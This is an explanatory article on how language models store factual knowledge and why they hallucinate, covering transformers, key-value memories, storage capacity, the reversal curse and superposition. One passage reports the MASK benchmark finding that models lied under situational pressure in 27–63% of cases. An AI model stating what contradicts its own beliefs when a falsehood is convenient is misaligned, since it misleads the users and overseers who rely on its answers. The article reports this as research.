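# How large language models store knowledge, and why they hallucinate when a prompt lacks context

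## How a language model produces an answer, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets billions of numbers inside the program. These numbers determine the words it produces in reply to a question. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are chatbots that run on such models. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is false and reads as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

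In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. GPT-5 said the meaning depends on context, then answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the four letters, and described it as a fund on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong. In genetics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that represents the variation among many genomes as a single graph (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024, *Building pangenome graphs*). None of the chatbots declined to answer or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation. Apparently none of them searched the web either, though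 Kalai and colleagues' note on that point is garbled.

### One token at a time

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

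The vertical bar means "given". To write an answer, the program samples one token, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likely tokens. The model gives each token i a score zᵢ, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). A token that is twice as likely as another at T = 1 is therefore four times as likely at T = 0.5. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that higher temperatures bring more variety and more risk of error. A low temperature doesn't guarantee a true answer, because the most likely continuation may be false.

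Some invented numbers show how a model could produce "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Suppose that after "PGGB stands for" the token "Perfect" has a probability of 4%. Once the program has drawn it, the rest of the answer has to fit, so "Guard" might get 30%, "Group" 50% and "Buy" 60%. The whole expansion then has a probability of 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0036, or about one in 280. Hundreds of other expansions may be about as likely, but the reader sees only the one that was drawn, without its probability. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, as DeepSeek did here, but they also sample that reasoning token by token.

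The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's numbers so that it assigns a high probability to the token that comes next in the training text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. This penalty favors output that resembles the training text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that it leads to some false statements even if that text contains none. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, using example conversations and people's ratings of its answers. This stage reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is partly because the usual tests reward guessing.

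### Inside the transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design made of many similar layers. The model first looks up each token in a table that assigns it an embedding, a list of numbers (thousands of them in a large model) that serves as the token's starting description. The layers then add to this list. If x is the list at one position in the text, each layer performs two steps:

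x ← x + output of the attention heads

x ← x + output of the MLP layer

Each layer adds its output to the list instead of replacing what was there, so the list is a running sum, called the residual stream. This lets later layers use the results of earlier ones, and it lets researchers measure how much a single component contributed to an answer.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At each position, it scores the earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted sum of the information from those positions. An example from Kalai and colleagues shows why a model needs this. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should end in "his mind". The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two words before it. Those are "out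 of" in both sentences, so if both sentences are equally common, a trigram model must get at least half of the endings wrong. An attention head can carry information about "She" to the end of the sentence.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the list at that position by a large table of numbers, applies a simple function that shrinks many of the results, and multiplies by another table. Much factual recall depends on these layers. After the last layer, the model compares the list at the final position with every token in the vocabulary to produce the scores z, from which the program samples.

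### Weights and context

Everything in an answer comes from the model's weights or its context. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in these tables, and they stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text available to the model at that moment: instructions, the question, any documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation. In the PGGB test, the context held little more than the question, so the expansions had to come from the weights. If the user had pasted in the abstract by Garrison and colleagues, the attention heads could have copied the right expansion from it.

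Web pages that a chatbot retrieves also enter through the context, as does the "memory" that some chatbots keep between conversations. De Boer and colleagues describe this memory as an explicit store of information about the user, separate from what the model learned in training. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. The context and the weights mix in practice, since the weights also determine how the model interprets the context, and the output doesn't show which words came from which source.

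### False about the world, or false to the document

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in machine translation the word first meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. When chatbots began to answer without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it broadly as fluent text that is inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence.

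The two standards can disagree. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarisation would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who tests general knowledge would call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose making the standard explicit. Whoever judges an answer has to name a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), state what part of it the model could see, and say which source takes precedence if sources conflict. Each claim in the answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* applies this to actions too. For example, a program hallucinates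 if it tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

The benchmark *HalluWorld* (2026) applies the definition to grid worlds, chess and computer-terminal tasks, where the reference world is fully known. Leading models made few errors about what they could directly observe, but they still made errors about what they had seen earlier and what would happen next.

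Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, draw the line elsewhere. For them an answer is a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or with the context, and its truth is a separate matter, which they call factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces this dispute and sides with the separation. Applying each definition to the other's examples shows where they part:

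| Answer | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A model with training data up to September 2023 gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, after Paris 2024 | No: it matches the training data | Yes, if the reference world is the present one |
| A document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars; asked what the document says, the model answers Paris | Yes: it contradicts the context | Yes, if the document outranks the real world |
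| A description of "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist | Yes | Yes |
| The fictional country of Freedonia has two million people | Yes: nothing supports it | Not by itself: its status is "unknown" |

Both definitions are hard to apply. Few outsiders can search a commercial model's training data, so Bang and colleagues have to either assume that it includes Wikipedia or ask about things they made up. Liu and colleagues need a reference world, but nobody has a complete one for open questions. They also want to exclude cases in which a model sounds confident because of its training incentives rather than a wrong picture of the world, but their formal test cannot identify these cases because it covers only the claims in the output.

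We can draw on each of these definitions to define a hallucination as a plausible, specific statement by a model that is false or unsupported by anything in its training data or context.

### Errors of other kinds

An outdated answer is false today, so a literal reading of this definition would include it. It is worth treating separately because the model that names Tokyo has reproduced its training data correctly, and the remedy is newer information. A popular misconception that the training text repeats many times is also worth treating separately, since a model that repeats it has reproduced its training data correctly too.

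Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made so that the listener will accept it. They define a model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. They first ask the model about a fact in a setting where a false answer would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement, and then ask about the same fact neutrally three times. Ten widely used models of early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Across 27 models, more training compute was associated with greater accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honesty (−0.60), which suggests that lying and ignorance are different problems. The PGGB answers do not meet the definition of a lie, because nobody put the chatbots under pressure. If a model gave a new expansion every time, Ren and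 colleagues would record it as having no belief.

In a reasoning slip, the model has the facts but combines them wrongly, as when it gives 50 for 5 + 5 × 5. When it misreads a question, the model answers something other than what the user asked. De Boer and colleagues cite the trick question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, to which both people and models tend to answer "two", even though it was Noah who took the animals.

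Some researchers define hallucination more broadly. Alansari and Luqman include both wrong sums and ignored instructions. So do Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *PRISM*, a test of 9,448 items whose "hallucination" score averages four failure rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average of 24 models, 13.9%. Its rates were 13.8% for wrong or outdated knowledge, 6.4% for missing knowledge, 19.7% for reasoning and 15.8% for following instructions, so nearly two thirds of its score came from reasoning and instruction-following errors rather than invented facts. The models' rankings on wrong knowledge and on instructions were also only weakly correlated (0.26). A published hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors it includes.

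### Why some authors prefer "confabulation"

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus. A language model perceives nothing, so Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, recommend "confabulation", the psychiatric term for a false memory that a person produces without meaning to deceive, though they concede that the word is less familiar. De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for chatbots, but they think "hallucination" suits speech-recognition programs, which sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke.

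Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D. If the model had learned a misconception from its training data, it would give the same wrong answer each time. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also treat confabulation as a subset of hallucination, in which a model gives incompatible answers to the same question.

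This makes confabulation measurable. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same and 0.67 if they split six to four. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in about 79% of comparisons. The models were small and are now old, but the result indicates that many of their errors were arbitrary. The three PGGB answers cannot show this because each came from a different system, and testing for it would require asking each system several times.

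### Three hard cases

Any definition of hallucination has to account for lucky guesses. If a model names a random birthday for each of 365 strangers, it will be right about once, and that answer has no better basis than the other 364. A definition based only on truth would not count the correct guess as a hallucination, but one that also requires answers to be supported would. The sotorasib example is harder to classify. The training text presumably supports the correct answer, but the model does not reliably reproduce it. A grader who sees a single "G12C" will mark it as correct, and can discover the inconsistency only by sampling the model repeatedly.

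Suppose a user works at a company where PGGB is the name of a committee, and the chatbot answers "PanGenome Graph Builder". The answer is useless to the user because the prompt did not say which PGGB was meant, but it is true and well supported, so it is not a hallucination. The chatbot would be hallucinating if it added that the memo on the user's desk is about genome software.

Alansari and Luqman distinguish fiction written on request from hallucination by its purpose, since the user wants invention and nobody takes the result for a factual report. They acknowledge that some cases are unclear. Liu and colleagues' method settles most of these by checking a story against its own reference world. If a user asks for a story set in Freedonia, the model may call the capital Freedstadt, and it makes an error only if it later contradicts the story. In Liu and colleagues' own example, the user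 asks for the capital as a matter of fact, and "Freedstadt" is a hallucination because, according to a retrieved document, Freedonia comes from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital.

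## What it means for a fact to be stored in a model's weights

When a chatbot gives Tokyo as the capital of Japan without a document or web page in its context, the answer comes from its weights, so it is natural to say that the model contains the fact. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested whether a language model could serve as a database. They wrote each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Japan, capital, Tokyo), and turned it into a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Japan is ___". They then measured how high the model ranked the true word among all the words in a fixed list. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), BERT-large, an early Google model, was competitive on this test with systems trained to extract facts from text. The same paper points out that the score is only a lower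 bound, because a model that fails on one wording may succeed on another.

A database stores each fact in one record. Every query about Japan's capital reads the same record, so the answer is the same however the user asks, and correcting the record corrects every answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) calls this a single source of truth. A database also returns an empty result when a fact is missing, for example if nobody has entered a capital for the fictional country of Freedonia. The test by Petroni and colleagues can't show whether a model has a single source of truth. It also can't produce an empty result, because some word always ranks first, even for a country that does not exist.

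### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, observed that an MLP layer, with its two tables of numbers, does almost the same calculation as a key-value memory, an older neural-network component. Let x be the input, f the function between the two tables, kᵢ the i-th list of numbers in the first table (a key) and vᵢ the i-th list in the second (a value). Then

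mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The dot product x · kᵢ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the input resembles the key. The coefficient mᵢ determines how much of value i goes into the output. Geva, Schuster and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value raises the scores of the tokens that usually follow that pattern. For example, one key might respond to phrases about Japan's capital, and its value would raise the score of "Tokyo".

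According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a layer usually has four times as many of these pairs as the embedding has numbers. A model that describes each token with 4,096 numbers would therefore have 16,384 pairs per layer. In the older memories, the coefficients had to sum to one. An MLP layer has no such rule, so any number of keys can be active at once, and the output is the sum of all their values. A fact therefore doesn't need a pair to itself.

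Recall also involves more than one layer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how a model completes a prompt that names a subject and a relation, such as "The capital of Japan is". At the last token of the subject, "Japan", the early MLP layers add many attributes of Japan to the running sum, whichever relation the prompt names. Information about the relation, "capital", moves to the final position. Attention heads there then extract the matching attribute from the sum at "Japan", and the model produces "Tokyo".

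The roles of attention and MLP layers in storing facts may vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on both components in several models. In GPT-type models, the early MLP layers were key to storing facts, as the key-value account predicts. In models built on Alibaba's Qwen, the associations were more concentrated in attention.

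### A memory with three facts

A small example shows how a table of numbers can return facts without containing a list of them. It uses the simplest kind of associative memory, which leaves out the function f and which Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, take as the starting point for their analysis of MLP layers. The memory is a single table W, the sum of one small table per fact:

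W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

Here v kᵀ is the table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. Suppose the facts have these invented vectors:

| Fact | Key (the country) | Value (the capital) |
|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Japan → Tokyo | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Kenya → Nairobi | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

The rows of W are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each row matches a single key because the values are so simple. With realistic values, every entry of W would mix contributions from all three facts.

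To look up a country, we multiply W by its key and compare the result with each capital's value. This gives a score for each capital, and we turn the scores into probabilities as a language model does with its token scores, here at a temperature of 0.2. The last row is a query for Freedonia, which we did not store in the memory, with the key (0.48, 0.6, 0.64).

| Query | Paris | Tokyo | Nairobi | Most likely answer |
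|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paris, 99% |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Tokyo, 88% |
| Kenya | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | Nairobi, 88% |
| Freedonia | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.87 | Nairobi, 72% |

The memory returns Nairobi for Freedonia because Freedonia's key happens to resemble Kenya's. It cannot return an empty result. Even if all three scores were zero, converting them to probabilities would give each capital one third. To decline such a question, a model needs another mechanism that responds to unfamiliar names and raises the score of an answer like "I don't know".

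The row for Japan shows what limits this kind of memory. Tokyo gets a score of 1 from its own fact, which Garcia and colleagues call the signal. Nairobi gets 0.6 because the keys for Japan and Kenya overlap, which they call cross-talk. The right answer therefore leads by a margin of 0.4. Storing more facts creates more overlaps, and eventually a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

An MLP layer can do better than the plain table because of its nonlinear step. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer is equivalent to a memory like W that replaces the dot product with a different measure of similarity. The version they build approximates the square of the dot product. In the example, squaring would reduce the cross-talk between Japan and Kenya from 0.6 to 0.36 and raise the margin to 0.64. It would not help with Freedonia, where Nairobi would still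 come first with a score of 0.76.

Garcia and colleagues count a fact as stored if the right value scores higher than every other value when the layer receives the exact key. In a transformer, though, attention heads deliver the key mixed with some information from the surrounding words. To test the effect of this, the researchers hid one key among meaningless tokens. An MLP layer that stored every fact by their definition still led to wrong answers when the smallest gap between a right value's score and the next highest score was close to zero. A layer can therefore store a fact that the rest of the model can't reliably retrieve.

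### Facts in the embeddings

In the three-fact memory, the facts were stored in W, and the vector for Japan contained nothing about Tokyo. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) study the opposite arrangement in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, where the facts are in the embeddings. Each subject's embedding is a superposition, or sum, of vectors for its attributes, one for each relation. The embedding for Japan might have one block of numbers that encodes Tokyo and another that encodes Japanese. The MLP layer contains no facts about Japan and only has to select the block for the relation in the question. It can do this by subtracting a large number from every number in the other blocks, because its function turns negative numbers into zero.

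One proof concerns a one-layer transformer that has to memorise N subjects and R relations, where each relation assigns every subject a different attribute at random. It shows that an embedding of 6R log N + 1 numbers is long enough, with an MLP layer whose width also grows only as R log N. Each doubling of the number of subjects adds the same amount to the embedding's length. But the model still needs an embedding for every subject, so it has about as many parameters in total as a model that keeps the facts in its MLP layer.

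Training produces this arrangement on its own, at least in small models. Models with trainable embeddings memorised all 65,536 facts (4,096 subjects with 16 relations each) using 128 numbers per embedding. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the embeddings at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the models needed 512 numbers per embedding.

The strongest evidence that the MLP layer is not a lookup table for the facts it was trained on comes from an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues. After training a model, they froze its MLP layer and drew a new set of random facts. They calculated embeddings that would encode the new facts in the same way as the old ones, put these embeddings into the model, and tested it without further training. A lookup table for the old facts would have scored at chance, but the frozen layer reached what the paper describes as substantial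 accuracy. When they repeated the test on models trained with fixed random embeddings, accuracy was near chance.

For large pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from a model's internal description of a subject to the token for the right attribute. On a benchmark of Wikipedia facts and three models from the Llama and Qwen families, the map ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The attributes were easier to read from the middle and later layers than from the initial embeddings. This fits the account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, in which early layers add a subject's attributes before attention extracts one. Both accounts of storage could then be right about different parts of a model. Early MLP layers may work as key-value memories that build up a rich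 description of the subject, and later components may select from it.

The geometric account also predicts what kinds of errors a model makes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models whose embeddings were too short for all the facts. With 48 numbers per embedding, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the wrong answers were another attribute of the right subject, compared with 0.37% if errors were random. This is like naming the city where a person works when asked where she was born. The correct answer typically ranked third among 4,096 candidates. Ravfogel and colleagues note a resemblance to hallucinations in which a model confuses one capital with another, but they haven't tested the connection in pretrained models. An unfamiliar subject should also cause errors, since the selecting layer passes on whatever numbers are in the relevant block.

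Facts that a model stores separately don't automatically combine. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in a single pass, a model has to find the wife and then her mother. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a transformer can follow a chain of k relations this way if it has a very wide MLP layer, whose width grows with N × R, or embeddings whose length grows with Rᵏ. With 16 relations and a chain of four, Rᵏ is 65,536. If the model writes down each intermediate answer, every step becomes a simple lookup and the model needs almost none of this extra width or length. In their experiments, models that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect on chains of up to four relations, while models that answered directly became much worse as the chains got longer and the number of relations increased.

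### How much fits

There is a minimum number of parameters for any set of facts, however the model stores them. A fact that picks one of 4,096 possible answers carries 12 bits of information, since 2¹² = 4,096. If there are K such facts with V possible answers each, there are Vᴷ different sets of facts that the world could have presented. A model design that can store any of them needs at least as many different settings of its weights. With P parameters of b bits each there are 2^(bP) settings, so

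P ≥ K log₂V / b

A million facts of 12 bits each would need at least six million parameters if each parameter held two bits.

Trained models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter under favourable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found this limit by training models on synthetic biographies and other artificial facts, whose information content they could calculate exactly. The limit held even after they rounded each parameter to eight bits. A model with seven billion parameters could thus store about 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, from a study that separates memorisation from generalisation.

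In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this efficiency by calculating the weights of a fact-storing MLP layer directly, without training. Their layer maps each key to a short code, then expands the code into a vector that favours the right answer. The code only has to distinguish the right answer from the others, so its length grows with log V. If the answers' embeddings are reasonably well spread out, the number of parameters grows as K log V, the same rate as the theoretical minimum. For an earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues, the guaranteed bound was K log¹²V.

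Garcia and colleagues reach the same rate by way of cross-talk. For F facts, embeddings of length d and m key-value pairs, they show that the smallest margin in their construction is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where C is a constant. The margin stays positive if m × d grows in proportion to F log F, and m × d is, up to a constant factor, the number of parameters in the layer. This assumes evenly spread embeddings, and clustered ones cost more.

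The number of parameters grows at the same rate in both constructions as in trained layers, but trained layers need about 20 times fewer parameters than the layer by Dugan and colleagues and 6 to 10 times fewer than the best version by Garcia and colleagues. Training evidently produces a more efficient mechanism, so the matching growth rate is weak evidence that real models use either construction.

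These capacities also depend on repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit when each appeared 100 times. In the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, each of the 65,536 facts could appear up to about 230 times in training. Lu and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, assuming 100 passes through the data. The constructed layers are not trained and need no repetition, since each fact enters the formula once. They therefore show how much weights can hold, but not how much training would store in them.

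Ordinary training text repeats some facts many times and mentions others only once, so even a model with room for 14 billion bits may well lack a birthday that appeared on a single web page. The text around a fact also affects whether a model stores it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored more knowledge when each training text began with the name of its source website, such as wikipedia.org, apparently because the models learned which sites were rich in facts.

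### Facts that work in one direction

Someone who knows that Tokyo is the capital of Japan can usually say which country's capital is Tokyo. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a language model may fail to do this. They invented celebrities by having GPT-4 write names and descriptions, which they paired at random so that the pairs could not have been in any model's training data. They trained models further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that a model that had learned "A is B" was no more likely to produce A after "B is" than a random name.

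The same gap appeared, in milder form, with facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues also note that a model can infer "B is A" if "A is B" is in its context. Since the model can draw the inference, the failure therefore concerns what training puts into the weights.

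Both accounts of storage make this failure unsurprising. The three-fact memory maps countries to capitals. To find a country from its capital, it would need a table with the rows and columns swapped, or a second entry with Tokyo as the key. In the geometric account, training can put Tokyo in Japan's embedding without putting Japan in Tokyo's. Neither toy model proves that large models fail for this reason.

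How a model is trained affects how well it does on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill gaps in a text. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama was never right. A modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

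Golovneva and colleagues argue that more data alone won't remove the reversal curse. A few words and names are very common and most are rare (Zipf's law), so many facts will appear in only one direction even in trillions of tokens. Elhelo and colleagues still cite the curse in 2026 as an example of how recall depends on the form of the question. But the experiments on it date from 2023 and 2024, and they don't show how often the largest current models fail this way. A model that answers correctly in both directions may have been trained on text that states the fact both ways.

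### Facts that depend on the form of the question

Elhelo and colleagues asked whether a model draws on the same stored fact when the question changes form but not direction. They tested OLMo-3-7B on 230 facts of five kinds, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters, and asked about each fact in six formats. They checked 105 published copies of the model, saved at different points in its training, to see when each fact appeared in each format. They counted a fact as present when the average probability of the right answer over ten wordings, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6.

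If all formats draw on one store, a fact that the model can produce in one format should be available in any other format it has learned to handle. This was true in only 52.1% of the 1,031 testable cases. For a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 49.7%.

| Format | Example | Training step at which the model could handle the format | Facts available when expected |
|---|---|---|---|
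| Sentence completion | The capital city of France is | 70,000 | 32% |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | 70,000 | 47% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 85,000 | 50% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities | 99,000 | 72% |
| Choose the wrong answer | What is not the capital, with two cities | 868,000 | 42% |
| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | Late stage, training on long texts | 65% |

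These figures probably overstate the separation. Elhelo and colleagues count the model as able to handle a format if it gets a quarter of the facts right in that format, so some failures may occur because the model had only partly learned the format. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 also lowers the larger model's failure rate from 50.3% to 33.5%, though it leaves fewer cases to test.

Their second experiment avoids this problem because it uses only facts that a finished model gets right in every format. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons (a neuron is one of the key-value pairs described above) whose removal would make the model get that fact wrong in that format without affecting anything else. They repeated this for four models and tested the results on wordings that the search had not used.

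Elhelo and colleagues found such sets of components throughout. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the set for one format reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29–89% across formats. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Damaging a model's answer to an open question about a country's language can therefore leave its answer to the multiple-choice version almost unchanged. When the researchers replaced the country's name with meaningless letters and copied in only the selected components' activity from a normal run, the model recovered 69–102% of the accuracy it had lost.

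Testing on new wordings partly answers the objection that a search through so many components was bound to find something. Elhelo and colleagues also consider whether the model could have one shared store that each format accesses by its own route. Removing the store should then harm the fact in every format, and removing a route should harm every fact in that format, but neither happened. However, the search penalised any set that harmed other formats, so it would have avoided shared components even if they existed. The experiment therefore shows that each format relies on some components of its own for a given fact, though the formats may also share others. It covers only well-known facts, so it doesn't show how models store obscure ones.

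Written reasoning can make up for some of the damage from removing components. On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own components from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, reduced accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly but by only 12–30% when it reasoned in writing first. Removing a different format's components reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11–31% for answers after reasoning. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on several formats' components at once. So a wrong answer to a direct question is poor evidence that a model lacks the fact, and a model that answers correctly in one format may still fail in another.

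## Why stored knowledge cannot be read off the weights

A model may give a fact when asked in one format and miss it when asked in another, so questioning it gives an incomplete picture of what it has stored. Inspecting the weights would avoid this problem, but nobody can yet read a large model's facts from them. People often call such a model a black box for this reason, but the phrase has at least three meanings.

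### Three meanings of "black box"

A model can be a black box because its developer keeps the weights secret. Outsiders can send questions to GPT-5 or Claude and read the answers, but they can't examine the weights that produced them. A model can also be a black box because nobody understands its weights, even with full access to them. A user may also call a model a black box because its answers come with no record of the texts behind them.

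Anyone can download the weights of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, but they contain no entry for Japan's capital. The model's vocabulary list includes "Tokyo" but doesn't link it to Japan. That connection appears only when a program runs the model.

People who download an open-weight model can't interpret its weights, and they can't trace its answers to a source either. Training adjusts the same parameters for text after text, and the final weights don't record which text caused which change. A few developers, including those of OLMo, also publish their training data, which outsiders can search. But finding a sentence about Tokyo in that data doesn't prove that a particular answer depended on it.

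### More features than dimensions

Researchers who study the inside of a model look for features, which are directions in its internal activity that correspond to recognisable properties, such as "this text is about Japan". This work is harder because neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to a single feature, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They offer superposition as an explanation, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap.

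They demonstrated this with a small network that has to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how often the features occur. If all five are present most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the others. If they are rare and equally important, it keeps all five, and their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

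Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the rest are 144° apart. The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. Suppose the five features, in order around the pentagon, are Japan, opera, chess, tax and rain. The network measures each feature by taking the dot product of h with its direction. Before the offset and ReLU, this gives:

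| Present in the text | Japan | Opera | Chess | Tax | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Japan and chess | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The readings for absent features are interference. When only Japan is present, the network can remove them using ReLU, which deletes the negative readings, and an offset of −0.31, which deletes the rest of the interference. The offset also lowers Japan's reading to 0.69, and trained networks compensate by making the directions slightly longer. When Japan and chess occur together, the same steps remove both and leave only opera, which the text never mentions.

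This arrangement helps only if such coincidences are rare. If each of the five features is present in 5% of texts, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 2.3% of texts. If each is present in half of them, the figure is 81%. Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the harm from interference. In a network without ReLU, the harm always outweighs the benefit of representing more features than dimensions. With ReLU and rare features, the benefit is greater, so the network uses superposition. Most properties of real text, such as being about chess, are rare in this sense.

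Elhage and colleagues also define how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension. In larger toy networks, features often formed opposite pairs, with half a dimension per feature, or tetrahedra, with three quarters of a dimension per feature.

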